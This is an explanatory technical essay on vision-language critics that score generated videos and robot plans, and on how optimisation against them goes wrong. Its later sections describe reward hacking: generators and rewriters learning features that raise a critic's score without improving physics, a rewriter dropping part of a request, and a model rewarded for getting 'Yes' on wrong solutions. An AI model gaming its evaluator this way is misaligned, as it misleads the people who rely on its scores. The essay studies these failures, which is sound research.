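# Vision-language critics for generated video and robot plans, and how their scores can be gamed

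## What a vision-language critic is and what it is asked to judge

A vision-language critic is an AI model that takes a video and a written question about it and returns a number, a label or a few sentences of criticism. Researchers use these critics to grade generated videos and to get better ones, either by keeping the clip with the best score or by generating again using the criticism. Robotics groups do the same with generated videos of a robot at work, which other software converts into movements of a real robot arm.

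Suppose a prompt asks for a red ball flying at a brick wall. The generated video is sharp, the shadows are steady and the ball moves in a smooth arc, but it passes through the wall and comes out on the far side. The critic has to judge whether to accept this clip, which a person would reject at once. Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, a benchmark for generated robot videos, class this fault as a violation of solidity, the rule that an object should not penetrate a solid surface without clearing its edge. They add that a penetration may last only a few frames and fill a small part of the image, so nearly everything a critic receives from such a clip is fine.

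### The generator, the critic and the robot

The generator is the model whose output the critic judges. For video it is usually a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into footage. Training mixes a real video $x_0$ with increasing amounts of noise $\epsilon$, $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, until almost only noise is left. At each noise level, the model learns which small change makes the mixture more like a real video. To generate a video, it starts from pure noise and applies those changes step by step, with a text prompt guiding each one. Different starting noise gives a different clip for the same prompt, so a ball may bounce in one clip but not in another. Nothing in this procedure represents a wall as solid. Chi, Jia and colleagues (2025), whose system *WoW* generates and refines robot videos, argue that training on internet footage captures statistical correlations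 but leaves the model with a superficial grasp of physical causes.

The critic is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It usually receives only a sample of the frames. *WBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video models, samples two frames per second. At that rate, a ball can cross a wall between sampled frames, and the critic has to infer the crossing from a ball on the near side in one frame and a ball on the far side in the next.

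When the video is a plan for a robot, two more models are involved, a world model and an inverse dynamics model. A world model predicts what a scene will look like next, often given an action. Chi and colleagues write it as $s_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t, p_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ the action and $p_t$ a higher-level plan. A video generator that continues a scene from its first frame and an instruction can serve as a world model. An inverse dynamics model takes one video frame and the motion leading to the next, and infers the robot action that would produce the change. The version in *WoW* outputs a seven-dimensional command for the end of the robot's arm.

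An inverse dynamics model of this kind does not separately test whether the motion is possible. If a generated video shows a gripper sliding through the side of a cup, the model will still infer a command, and on a real table that command drives the gripper into the cup. Yang and colleagues say they check generated robot videos because undetected violations like this lead to wrong assessments of whether an action is feasible and safe.

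### Why use a language model to judge physics?

Video researchers already had automatic measures of quality, three of which are very common. Peak Signal-to-Noise Ratio (PSNR) compares a generated video with a reference video pixel by pixel. The Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM) also needs a reference, but compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones, using statistics of the features that a neural network extracts from each set.

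PSNR can give a physically wrong clip the same score as a correct one. Suppose the ball bounces in the reference video, and the generated clip matches it except that the ball is on the wrong side of the wall. If the ball covers half a percent of the frame, about one percent of the pixels are wrong, counting both where the ball is and where it should be. If each is off by half the brightness range, the mean squared error is 0.0025 of the squared range and the PSNR is 26 decibels. A correct bounce rendered five percent of the range too bright throughout has the same error and PSNR. So does a correct bounce at a slightly different angle, provided the ball doesn't overlap its reference position. FVD can't be used to judge a single clip because it describes a collection of clips.

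Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PhyGround*, a benchmark that scores videos against thirteen physical laws, explain that the older measures track similarity to a distribution or fidelity to pixels and were never meant to detect broken laws. Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PhyMetric*, a benchmark built on yes/no questions, attribute the failure to conventional quality measures working largely frame by frame. Every frame of the ball clip could pass as a photograph, even though the order of the frames is impossible.

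A VLM can at least be asked the right question, because it accepts questions in words. Chi and colleagues built their critic from a VLM for a different reason. They argue that FVD, PSNR and SSIM can assess visual fidelity but are inadequate for physical realism, and that researchers increasingly agree that video assessment should be based on VLMs. They are right about the older measures, but that doesn't show that a VLM does better. Chi and colleagues found general-purpose VLMs too imprecise for robot manipulation and trained theirs further on questions about real and generated robot videos.

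### Four forms of verdict

A VLM produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a score for every candidate. An engineer can therefore rate a video by asking the VLM a question that allows two answers and reading off the score of one of them. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the VLMs it tests. The prompt asks whether the video shows good physics, tells the model to be strict and permits only the replies 0 and 1. The video's score is the logit of "1", the model's raw value for that token before conversion to a probability.

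For the ball clip, a good critic would put almost all the probability on "0". A weaker critic might give "1" a probability of 0.55 for that clip and 0.60 for a second clip, in which the ball bounces. It would print "1" for both, but the underlying probabilities would still rank the second clip higher. This makes the method attractive for picking among many clips, but differences too small to change the printed answer can then decide which clip wins.

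*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train critics for video generators, describes two other ways to get a score from a VLM. One adds a small network that converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score. The other inserts special tokens, one for each quality being judged, and reads a score at each. The paper warns that all three methods can be too crude, giving quite different videos similar scores.

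A critic can give **a rating on a scale**. Lin and colleagues use 1 to 5, from fully implausible to fully plausible, and query their critic separately for each criterion, five to seven times per video. *WBench* asks for one of five words from "Perfect" to "Bad". Scales are useful because they can show how severe an error is. A ball that sinks slightly into the mortar before bouncing might get a 4 and the ball that goes straight through a 1, whereas a yes/no verdict would fail both. *PhysVista* (2026), a benchmark of physical understanding in VLMs, ties its five levels to severity for the same reason.

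Critics learn from people's labels, and people disagree about the middle of a rating scale. Lian and colleagues point to an earlier project, VideoScore, which in one trial reported agreement between annotators below 0.1 on a statistic where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *PhysVista* also includes a task that avoids the scale by asking which of two videos is more plausible, but comparison does not remove the disagreement. When Lian and colleagues had five annotators label the same material both ways, raw agreement was 77% for passing or failing single clips and 55% for choosing between two. They attribute the lower figure to pairs of similar quality, where annotators have to choose one video without seeing a reason to prefer it.

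**Answers to a list of questions.** *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026) gives a plain version. A VLM answers $K$ questions about a video, on matters such as penetration, gravity, continuity of motion and abnormal deformation. Each answer becomes 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and the score is the average:

$$\text{VLM-QA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(a_k)$$

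The ball passes three of those four questions, since it falls as a ball should, moves continuously and keeps its shape. It fails only on penetration, so it scores 0.75, an average that hides the exact fault the separate answers identified.

Meng and colleagues write eight questions for each scene and fix the right answers before any video exists. For a knife cutting a tomato, the questions include whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato then separates. For the ball, they would include "Does the ball touch the wall?" and "Does the ball end up behind the wall?", and the right answer to the second would be "no". A video's score is the share of answers that match. The right answers across the benchmark are balanced between "yes" and "no", so a critic that answers "yes" to everything scores about 50%, which gives readers a baseline for recognizing a worthless result.

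A critic can give its verdict as a **written criticism**. *TRAVL* (2025), which trains VLMs to better judge implausible physics, asks them whether the events in a video appear to follow physics principles, and then "Why?". If a video shows a ball passing through a wall, a useful reply would be: "The ball reaches the wall and continues through the bricks without slowing. It should bounce back." This form of verdict gives the most information because it includes both the fault and the remedy, which a system can put into its next prompt. However, written criticism doesn't sort clips by itself. To grade the replies, *TRAVL* needs a second language model to match each one to a multiple-choice answer.

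Designers often combine the forms. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) has its critic explain its reasoning before giving scores, which is meant to make the scores more reliable. However, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsLENS*, a benchmark of physical properties in robot videos, cite evidence that a plausible explanation can accompany wrong estimates of speed and acceleration.

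### Which quality is the score about?

In all four forms, the number could measure any of at least four qualities. Visual quality is how good the video looks. Semantic adherence is whether it shows what the prompt asked for. Physical plausibility is whether the events could happen under ordinary physics. Task success, which matters most for robots, is whether the job is done by the end.

The ball clip has excellent visual quality but fails on plausibility. Its semantic adherence depends on the prompt's wording, since the clip arguably satisfies a request for a ball flying at a wall but not a request for a ball that bounces off. Lin and colleagues rewrote their prompts to state the expected outcome, for example by adding to "a ball rolls across a table" that the ball reaches the edge and falls off. This gives a critic something definite to check, but it also brings semantic adherence closer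 to plausibility, because the prompt now describes physical behavior. The two still differ, since a ball that stops short of the edge fails the prompt without breaking any law of physics. Lin and colleagues therefore score semantic alignment separately from the physical laws.

Some critics do not make this separation. The "visual plausibility" score in *WBench* combines appearance, temporal consistency, object structure and physical common sense, so a middling score could mean a blurred video of a correct bounce or a good-looking video of an impossible one. Meng and colleagues make the same complaint about any broad question such as "Is this video physically plausible?", because picture quality, a mismatch with the prompt or the model's prior knowledge may sway the answer, and the score does not show which one did.

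The best evidence that a video can have one of these qualities without the other is in *PhysicsLENS*, where human annotators rated them separately. Milkey and colleagues gave four generators a starting frame and a prompt stating a property that the frame does not show, for example that the tea in an ordinary teapot is as thick as molasses. Annotators rated 47 of the 119 resulting videos mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of those 47 did not show the stated property. All four generators showed the molasses-like tea pouring as if it were thin, and one of those videos received the top rating for plausibility. Of the 28 videos that did show the stated property, 15 were implausible for other reasons. In one, a very heavy tape dispenser correctly stays put, but the robot's hand passes through it.

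In that study, MAGI had the highest average plausibility of any generator in these scenarios, 3.10 out of 4, but it completed the task in only two of its 30 videos (6.7%). HunyuanVideo 1.5 averaged only 2.24 for plausibility and completed the task in 72.4% of its videos. MAGI's robots often barely moved, which gave them few chances to violate the laws of physics. The study has one video per prompt and generator, so the exact figures could change if the videos were generated again, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. It is a problem for anyone who wants to improve robot videos by raising a plausibility score, since making the robots move less is an easy way to raise it.

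### Proxy scores and gaming

A proxy score is the number that a refinement procedure raises, standing in for the quality that people want. The critic's "1" logit is a proxy for physical plausibility. A false positive is a bad output that the critic accepts as good, such as the ball clip with a rating of 5. (Usage varies here. *TRAVL* treats the detection of a fault as the positive result, so its false positives are real videos that a model wrongly calls implausible.)

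Gaming the critic means raising the proxy score without raising the quality it is meant to measure, and it doesn't require intent. It can happen in best-of-N selection, which Yuan and colleagues define as generating N independent samples and keeping the one with the highest reward. Suppose a generator makes sixteen clips of the ball. In fifteen, the ball bounces, and the critic scores them between 0.6 and 0.8. In the sixteenth, the ball goes through the wall behind a puff of dust, and the critic, misled by the dust, gives it 0.9. The procedure returns the sixteenth clip simply because it has the highest score, even though the generator never received that score. A larger N gives more chances for such a clip to turn up.

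Researchers call the same failure reward hacking when the critic's scores are used to train the generator. Lian and colleagues describe one way it can happen. The usual training method teaches a critic to score good videos above bad ones, but doesn't limit how much the scores of good videos can differ. The critic can then give a few good videos far higher scores because of some incidental feature, and the generator learns to produce that feature because it raises the score.

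The critic's scores go up in either case, so detecting any of this takes an independent rater, either a human or a model that scores the result but plays no part in producing it. Yuan and colleagues had five people compare pairs of videos, with neither method always on the same side, and give separate preferences for physics, visual quality and match to the prompt. A second VLM is cheaper than human raters, but if dust misleads it in the same way, its agreement with the critic is little evidence that the scores are right.

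## How a critic's judgement is fed back into the generator

Engineers normally improve a neural network with a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong an output is. If the formula is differentiable, software can calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would affect the loss, then move each weight in the direction that lowers it. Physical realism has no simple formula. For the ball and the wall, a formula would have to find both objects among the pixels, locate the wall's surface and detect contact, and it still wouldn't work for a different scene, such as someone pouring tea.

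Chi and colleagues say the main reason to put a critic in the loop is that a system can then pursue an objective such as physical realism without anyone writing a loss function for it. The critic can describe a fault in words, and a video generator already takes words as input. Engineers can use the critic's judgement to rewrite the prompt, choose among several clips, revise a robot's plan or train a model. These routes differ in what they change and in how thoroughly they search for whatever the critic will rate highly.

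### Rewriting the prompt

SOPHIA, the refinement loop that Chi and colleagues built into *WoW* in September 2025, works only on the prompt. The generator is frozen, which means that its weights never change. The loop runs as follows:

1. A user types a short task. A refiner agent, which is software built around a prompt-rewriting module, expands it into a detailed prompt with physical constraints.
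2. The generator makes a video from that prompt.
3. The critic judges whether the video is physically plausible and fits the task.
4. If the verdict is "incomplete" or "failed", the critic returns feedback on errors and missing details. The refiner works this into a new prompt, and the loop returns to step 2.

Chi and colleagues trained their critic on questions about five dimensions: whether the task was completed, whether the action succeeded, whether the interactions were physically plausible (for example, in how objects deform or stay stable), how smoothly the robot moved, and overall quality. Only two or three of these concern physics, so the critic can give a "failed" verdict for reasons unrelated to physics.

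In the paper's example of this, the generator receives a starting image and the prompt "Cut the rope in the hand". In the first video, the robot cuts the rope with its gripper. The critic outputs "Failed. The robot arm did not use a cutting tool correctly." The generator then uses this feedback to make a second video, in which the robot cuts the rope with scissors.

Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can reflect on its errors and generalize to unfamiliar tasks. A more modest reading is that the critic added the need for a tool, which the prompt had never mentioned. That is still useful, and a bare score of 2 out of 5 could not have told the generator what was missing. However, the generator's output varies from run to run, so a second video from the unchanged prompt might also have included scissors. The loop also ends with an accepted video, so we don't know whether the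 real arm could work the scissors.

#### Why would better wording give better physics?

The approach assumes that the generator can already produce the right motion if the prompt describes it properly. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who developed the prompt-rewriting system *PhyPrompt*, prompted the video generator CogVideoX-5B to show wine pouring from a bottle into a glass. The level in the glass hardly changed, and an automatic evaluator gave the clip 3 out of 5 for physics. When they added the sentence "The level in the glass rises steadily" to the prompt, the same generator showed the glass filling, and the clip scored 5. They conclude that the prompt is the bottleneck. One pair of clips can't establish this in general, but it does show that a generator may leave out physics that it can depict when the prompt describes it.

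The generator may follow a prompt just as readily when it describes wrong physics. Chi and colleagues tried nine prompts with altered conditions, including gravity at a 45-degree angle and time freezing near the target, and report that their model adapted to such conditions. The prompt is therefore a powerful control, but a refiner that writes incorrect physics into it can make a video worse.

Chi and colleagues also offer a formal hypothesis. For any small distance $\epsilon$, there is a language with a finite vocabulary and finite sentences that gives different descriptions to any two videos differing by at least $\epsilon$. This is easy to accept, because one can divide the space of possible videos into a finite number of small cells and give each cell its own sentence. But the loop needs the generator to turn a sentence into the right video, and the hypothesis only covers mapping videos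 to sentences.

Some of the benefit of rewriting does not depend on a critic. In another of the paper's examples, the instruction is to clear a table, leaving only the blue objects. Before any video is generated, a VLM looks at the first frame, finds two screwdrivers and one blue tool, and rewrites the instruction as steps that put each screwdriver in a drawer. A test that compares SOPHIA's final video with one made from the user's original words therefore measures the combined effect of this initial rewrite and the later criticism.

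#### Criticism as a "textual gradient"

Chi and colleagues describe the critic's feedback as a "textual gradient", a term from earlier work on automatic prompt writing. In ordinary training, the gradient is a list of numbers that shows which way to adjust each weight. A prompt is made of words and has no such list, so the criticism indicates how to change it instead. For example, "The gripper passes through the side of the cup" suggests adding to the prompt that the gripper stops when it touches the cup.

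The analogy explains the purpose of the feedback, but it shouldn't inspire much confidence in the result. A small enough step against a real, nonzero gradient is certain to lower the loss, whereas acting on a written criticism may not improve the output, because the critic may misdescribe the fault, the refiner may overcorrect, or the new wording may have no effect on the generator.

#### When does the loop stop?

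SOPHIA repeats while the critic's verdict is "incomplete" or "failed", and the workflow description gives no maximum number of rounds. The system therefore returns the first video the critic accepts. Selecting videos this way can improve the results even if the rewriting has no effect.

Suppose that 30% of a generator's clips are good, and that the critic accepts 90% of good clips and 20% of bad ones. Each round then has a 27% chance of producing a good clip that passes and a 14% chance of producing a bad clip that passes. About 66% of accepted clips are therefore good, even though the prompts haven't improved. On a harder task where only 5% of clips are good, the same critic accepts a good clip in 4.5% of rounds and a bad one in 19%, so about four in five accepted clips are bad. Allowing more rounds doesn't help, because the loop just runs until a clip passes. If the critic's feedback improves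 the prompt, the generator produces a larger share of good clips, and the share of accepted clips that are good rises on both tasks.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Physics-Grounded Video Generation through VLM-Guided Iterative Self-Refinement*, use a different stopping rule. Their system receives three seconds of real video and has to generate the next five. They write the loop as

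$$p^{k+1} = g\big(f(h(p^k, v^{\text{pre}});\, B, I)\big)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $p^k$ is the prompt in round $k$, and $v^{\text{pre}}$ is the prefix video, the three seconds that the system has to continue.
- $h$ is the video generator, MAGI-1, which produces the continuation.
- $f$ is the VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It watches the continuation with the help of $B$, a short set of notes on physics, and $I$, the task instructions. It then writes a new description that stresses any physical cues the video missed or violated.
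- $g$ is a language model, GPT-4o, which condenses this description into the next prompt, $p^{k+1}$. Liu and colleagues added this step because the VLM's own text is often too long and poorly matched to what the generator expects.

Before the first round, the VLM uses the prefix video and a short description of the scene to predict what will happen next. The language model turns that prediction into $p^1$. As written, the formula doesn't use the scene description again, so if a continuation drifts away from the intended event, only the prefix video can help correct it.

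The loop ends when the prompt has almost stopped changing ($p^{k+1} \approx p^k$). This shows only that the VLM and the language model are no longer revising it much, although Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that they have drawn out enough of the generator's ability to model the physics. If the ball goes through the wall and the VLM fails to detect it, the prompt will stabilize just as it would after a correct bounce.

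Prompt rewriting generally puts little optimization pressure on the critic, because it makes one clip per round and, in both of these systems, the rewriter receives comments rather than a score to maximize. The pressure comes mainly from repeated attempts, and SOPHIA applies more of it because its loop can't end until the critic approves.

### Choosing among several clips

Best-of-N selection leaves the prompt unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ clips, so it can only return something the generator already produces. If a generator never used scissors in response to the rope prompt, all of a hundred clips would show the rope cut without a tool. If it used scissors in one clip out of ten, a set of sixteen would include at least one such clip 81% of the time.

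The larger $N$ is, the more strongly selection favours clips that the critic scores highly. With sixteen clips, the winner is in the top 6% by the critic's score, and with a hundred it is in the top 1%. A larger $N$ helps when the critic gives high scores to good clips. But suppose one clip in fifty has a flaw that the critic mistakes for excellence, like the puff of dust that hid the ball going through the wall. Such a clip appears in 28% of sets of sixteen and 87% of sets of a hundred, and it wins whenever it appears.

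Selection can also be part of a method presented as something else. Liu and colleagues found that extra rounds of rewriting did not help every video equally, so their best result combines the best outputs from six runs of their system, which differ in the round of rewriting and the number of denoising steps (16 or 32). They don't state who or what chose the best outputs. This matters because a VLM can make that choice for any new video, whereas a choice based on the benchmark's reference footage is possible only for videos in the benchmark.

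### Revising a robot's plan

A robot can use the critic to choose its next action. This builds on model predictive control, a standard method in robotics. The controller predicts where several possible sequences of actions would lead, carries out the first action of the best sequence, checks the new situation and starts again.

*VLMPC* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added VLMs to this procedure. At each step, a VLM takes the camera image and the goal, which can be a picture or a written instruction. It outputs a rough direction (+1, 0 or −1) for movement and rotation along each axis, and whether the gripper should be open or closed. The system samples $N$ action sequences around that suggestion, and a video model predicts the resulting frames for each. The robot then performs the first action from the sequence with the lowest cost, so every step is a best-of-$N$ selection.

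The VLMs don't grade the predicted videos themselves. They mark three things in the current camera image: the gripper, the next object to reach and anything the robot should avoid. A tracking program follows these through each predicted video. With a single obstacle, the cost is

$$C = \sum_{\tau} \big( \lVert e_\tau - s_\tau \rVert - \lVert e_\tau - o_\tau \rVert \big)$$

where $e_\tau$, $s_\tau$ and $o_\tau$ are the positions of the gripper, the target and the obstacle in predicted frame $\tau$. The cost falls as the gripper approaches the target or moves away from the obstacle.

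This cost, the distance to the target minus the distance to the obstacle, can be the same for a gripper that reaches the target and one that goes well past it. If the target is 10 units to the left of the obstacle, a gripper at the target has a cost of 0 − 10 = −10, and a gripper that has overshot by 20 units to the left has a cost of 20 − 30 = −10. The full system has some protection against this, because the robot takes a new image after every action and a VLM can switch to a second cost, the pixel difference between the predicted frames and a picture of the goal.

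The pixel cost can also be gamed, in the sense used here, without fooling a language model. When Zhao and colleagues used it alone on a real robot arm, the arm moved straight to the final position and skipped the steps in between. Moving the arm to the bowl makes the scene look more like the goal image, whether or not the arm is carrying the banana that belongs in the bowl. The success rate on that task was 0%, compared with 60% for the full system.

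Zhao and colleagues compared their system, VLMPC, with Video Language Planning (2023), an earlier method that uses a VLM and a text-to-video model to generate long videos, from which software extracts robot actions. In a simulated task of moving blocks to different areas of a board, VLMPC succeeded in 70% of 50 starting layouts and Video Language Planning in 64%. This difference of about three layouts is too small to show which design is better.

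VLMPC gives no explanation of why a sequence lost. Chi and colleagues tested a loop that does give the planner feedback, on a task of separating cubes of different colors and stacking cubes of the same color. A VLM acting as planner proposes a step, the world model *WoW* generates a frame showing the result, and a VLM acting as critic comments on whether the step makes progress. If the step fails in the generated frame, the planner can use the comment to propose another. The loop changes only the plan, not the weights of the planner, world model or critic.

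Errors can enter this arrangement in two ways. The critic may approve a bad frame, as before. The world model may also show a cube resting safely on a tower that would topple in reality, and even a critic that interpreted the frame perfectly would approve it. Zhao and colleagues list a mismatch between predicted video and actions as a limitation of their system. A planner that revises until the imagined result passes will tend to select plans that turn out worse in reality than the world model predicts. The world model's errors can also build up over a long plan if each imagined step starts from the last.

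### Training on the score

Refining a video leaves the generator unchanged for the next request, but training on the critic's scores changes a model's weights, which influences every later output.

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). To train a video generator, an engineer has it make several clips from one prompt and has the critic score them. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce the clips that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce those that scored below it. GRPO needs only a numerical score from the critic, so the engineer doesn't need access to the critic's internal workings.

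#### Training the rewriter instead of the generator

Wu and colleagues apply GRPO to a language model that rewrites prompts. They first train it on 160 examples of physical reasoning, including one that explains why soda poured in a space station forms floating spheres. Then, for each user prompt, the model writes four new versions, and the frozen generator CogVideoX-2B makes one video from each. An automatic evaluator scores the videos from 1 to 5 for semantic adherence and for physics. Each rewrite receives an advantage

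$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for its video and $\bar{r}$ is the average over the four. If the rewards are 3, 4, 4 and 5, the advantages are −1, 0, 0 and +1. Training makes the last rewrite more likely and the first less likely. With only one video per rewrite, a lucky clip earns its wording credit that it may not deserve, and the training has to average this out over many prompts. It runs for 250 steps. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for straying from the starting model hold it back.

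The reward changes as training proceeds:

$$R(t) = e^{-\alpha t/T}\, r_{\text{sa}} + \big(1 - e^{-\alpha t/T}\big)\, r_{\text{pc}}$$

Here $r_{\text{sa}}$ is the score for semantic adherence, $r_{\text{pc}}$ is the score for physics, $t$ is the current step out of $T$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the weighting changes. At first all the weight is on matching the prompt, and it then shifts toward physics.

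Wu and colleagues needed the shifting reward because rewarding physics alone made the videos match their prompts less well. The share of videos scoring at least 4 rose from 55.8% to 65.2% for physics but fell from 43.4% to 39.4% for semantic adherence. With the shifting reward, both shares rose, to 66.8% and 47.8%. The evaluation uses the same two scales as the reward, and the paper reports no human ratings, so these figures show that training raised the scores but not that people would see better physics.

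One of the paper's examples suggests how a rewriter can lose part of a request. The user asked for a heavy hammer hitting a nail into a plank. A rewriter trained with fixed, equal weights on the two scores produced a prompt about a hammer striking a plank, with no nail. A hammer hitting bare wood is surely easier to depict correctly than a nail sinking into it. Wu and colleagues treat the missing nail as a semantic failure, and a critic asked only about physics would have no basis for penalizing it.

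Freezing the generator limits how far the evaluator's score can be gamed. The rewriter can learn to request easier scenes or use phrases that happen to raise the score, but the generator can't learn new visual tricks for raising it. Training the generator removes that limit and causes several of the failures described later in the experiments on generator training.

#### Passing gradients through the critic

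A VLM is a neural network, so software can calculate how small changes in a video affect its answer. The critic's answer about physical realism can therefore be turned into a loss function, even if physical realism itself has no simple one. *PhyCo* (Narayanan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train a video generator directly.

One system lets a user set physical properties such as friction, bounciness, softness and the force applied to an object. Extra layers, called a ControlNet, feed these settings into a frozen video model. The researchers train the layers on simulated videos, then train them again with a vision-language model as critic. The critic answers yes/no questions, such as whether the friction lies between two given values. To check the direction of a force, software draws a blue sector over the video and the critic judges whether the object's movement stays inside it.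 These questions are better defined than asking whether a video "looks physical", because the settings determine the right answers. The critic therefore checks whether the video obeys the settings, which is only part of whether it obeys physics.

The loss compares the VLM's logits for the correct and the incorrect reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLM}} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\zeta_+^{(i)} - \zeta_-^{(i)}\big)$$

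For question $i$, $\zeta_+^{(i)}$ is the logit of the correct answer, $\zeta_-^{(i)}$ is the logit of the incorrect answer, and $\sigma$ converts their difference into a probability. If the two logits are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the correct answer's logit is 2 higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it is 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss keeps falling as the correct answer's logit rises relative to the other, so training continues to widen the gap even after the critic outputs the correct answer.

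Narayanan and colleagues give the critic a video generated in ten denoising steps from the first frame, the prompt and the settings. This is closer to what a user would get than the output of ordinary diffusion training, which is a noisy real video that the model has cleaned up in a single step. They explain that the single-step output is blurry and that its noisy input still carries traces of the real motion, so an object might seem to slide in the right direction because it did so in the original footage, when the model would have got it wrong on its own. The VLM receives at most sixteen frames at half resolution. Training then backpropagates the loss through the VLM, the decoder that turns the video model's internal representation into frames, and the video model, and updates the ControlNet layers.

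Following the critic's gradient is the most direct way to raise its score. GRPO uses only how clips score relative to each other, whereas the gradient shows how to change each pixel the critic sees to make the correct answer more likely. Some of those changes will make the friction look right, but others may exploit a quirk in how the VLM processes the image, and the gradient doesn't distinguish between them. The critic correctly answers about 85% of yes/no questions about simulated videos held out from its training, which leaves room for such quirks. That accuracy was measured on ordinary simulator output, not on videos optimized to raise the critic's score.

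Narayanan and colleagues leave out the usual diffusion loss at this stage because they found that training on both losses was less stable and gave less consistent physics. As a result, no term in the loss keeps the videos close to real or simulated footage. Instead, freezing the video model and training for only 100 iterations on each group of physical properties limit how far the videos can drift.

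### Is the critic a verifier?

Chi and colleagues compare SOPHIA to a prover-verifier system, in which one model (the prover) proposes a solution and another (the verifier), often simpler or more specialized, checks it. Researchers have applied the idea to mathematical proofs and computer code. In SOPHIA, the refiner is the prover and the critic is the verifier. Chi and colleagues claim to be the first to apply the scheme successfully to video generation.

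The comparison captures the division of labor, and the hope behind it is reasonable because checking is often easier than producing. Someone who couldn't draw a convincing splash can still spot a bad one. But programmers can run code against tests, and software can check formal proofs, while SOPHIA's loop has no check on a video's physical plausibility beyond the critic's own judgement.

Chi and colleagues also write that the prover "learns to generate outputs that are accepted by the Verifier". SOPHIA's refiner doesn't learn in the usual sense, because the loop rewrites prompts during use without training the video generator. The description fits PhyPrompt and PhyCo better. It also accurately describes optimizing a proxy, since accepted outputs are sure to be realistic only if the critic rejects everything unrealistic.

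The comparison is loosest on whether the critic improves. The paper calls the critic a "Dynamic Critic Model Team", but it describes fine-tuning the critic only once, on a prepared set of questions. It describes no later step of labelling the generated videos that wrongly passed and training the critic on them. Without such a step, if a certain kind of prompt produces impossible videos that convince the critic, those videos will keep passing. Chi and colleagues do suggest that a robot's success or failure in the real world could serve as a reward for training the world model with GRPO. This would add evidence from outside the critic, but it would correct only the generator, and the critic would still make the same mistakes.

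The training methods have the same limitation. Narayanan and colleagues freeze their critic while they train against it, and PhyPrompt keeps its evaluator fixed while the rewriter learns. Retraining a critic on its own mistakes would require finding the bad videos it rated as good, and its scores can't distinguish those from videos that are actually good.

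## What theory predicts when a system is optimised against an imperfect critic

When a system searches for high scores from a fixed critic, the result depends on the critic's mistakes and on how hard the system searches. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It suggests that high scores track real quality early in training, but that strong optimization then pushes a model toward unusual outputs that were rare in the critic's training data. Simple arithmetic shows that some of the problem arises even without this shift.

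### A critic that mostly measures polish

Suppose each clip has a level of physical plausibility, $P$, and a level of visual polish, $V$. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The critic's score correlates 0.3 with plausibility and 0.95 with polish, which leaves room for only a little noise $e$:

$$S = 0.3P + 0.95V + 0.09e$$

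The score is then also standard normal, and the highest of 16 such scores is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Since all the variables have the same spread, the average gain in each quality is 1.77 times its correlation with the score. Best-of-16 selection therefore improves physics by 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations and polish by 0.95 × 1.77 = 1.68.

Selection improves the physics, since a clip 0.53 standard deviations above average has better physics than about 70% of clips. But a critic that measured plausibility perfectly would gain slightly more (0.56) by picking the better of two clips, so most of the search selects for polish. In about three cases out of ten, the winning clip has worse physics than the average clip.

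The result changes if plausibility and polish are not independent. They may conflict in some scenes, because a dramatic splash looks better than a small one but is harder to get right. If the critic keeps the same weights and the correlation between the two qualities is −0.4, the highest-scoring of 16 videos has physics about 0.16 standard deviations below average. With these weights, selection makes the physics worse than average once the correlation falls below roughly −0.32.

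The example also assumes that the critic is as informative about the best-scoring clips as about ordinary ones. If so, more clips always help, and the physics gain rises from 0.53 with 16 clips to 0.70 with 64.

### Rare clips that fool the critic

This example adds the rare flaw described earlier, which appears in one clip in fifty and makes the critic rank that clip above every other. If clips are independent and the rate is the same for every prompt, the chance that a set of $N$ clips contains at least one flawed clip is $1 - 0.98^N$. The damage depends on how bad the flawed clips are. In the table, the flawed clips have physics two standard deviations below average, and all other clips are the same as in the first example.

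| Clips generated | Chance that one fools the critic | Average physics of the winner if no clip could fool it | Average physics of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 8% | +0.31 | +0.13 |
| 16 | 28% | +0.53 | −0.17 |
| 64 | 73% | +0.70 | −1.26 |

Choosing from four clips is better than taking the first one, but choosing from 16 is worse. The critic's score rises with each row of the table. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, credits Gao and colleagues with finding the same pattern in trained reward models, where true quality peaks and then falls as optimization continues. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports it in a language model rewarded according to its own answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learned to get a "Yes" for wrong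 solutions. Including the true answers for 1% of prompts was enough to prevent the collapse.

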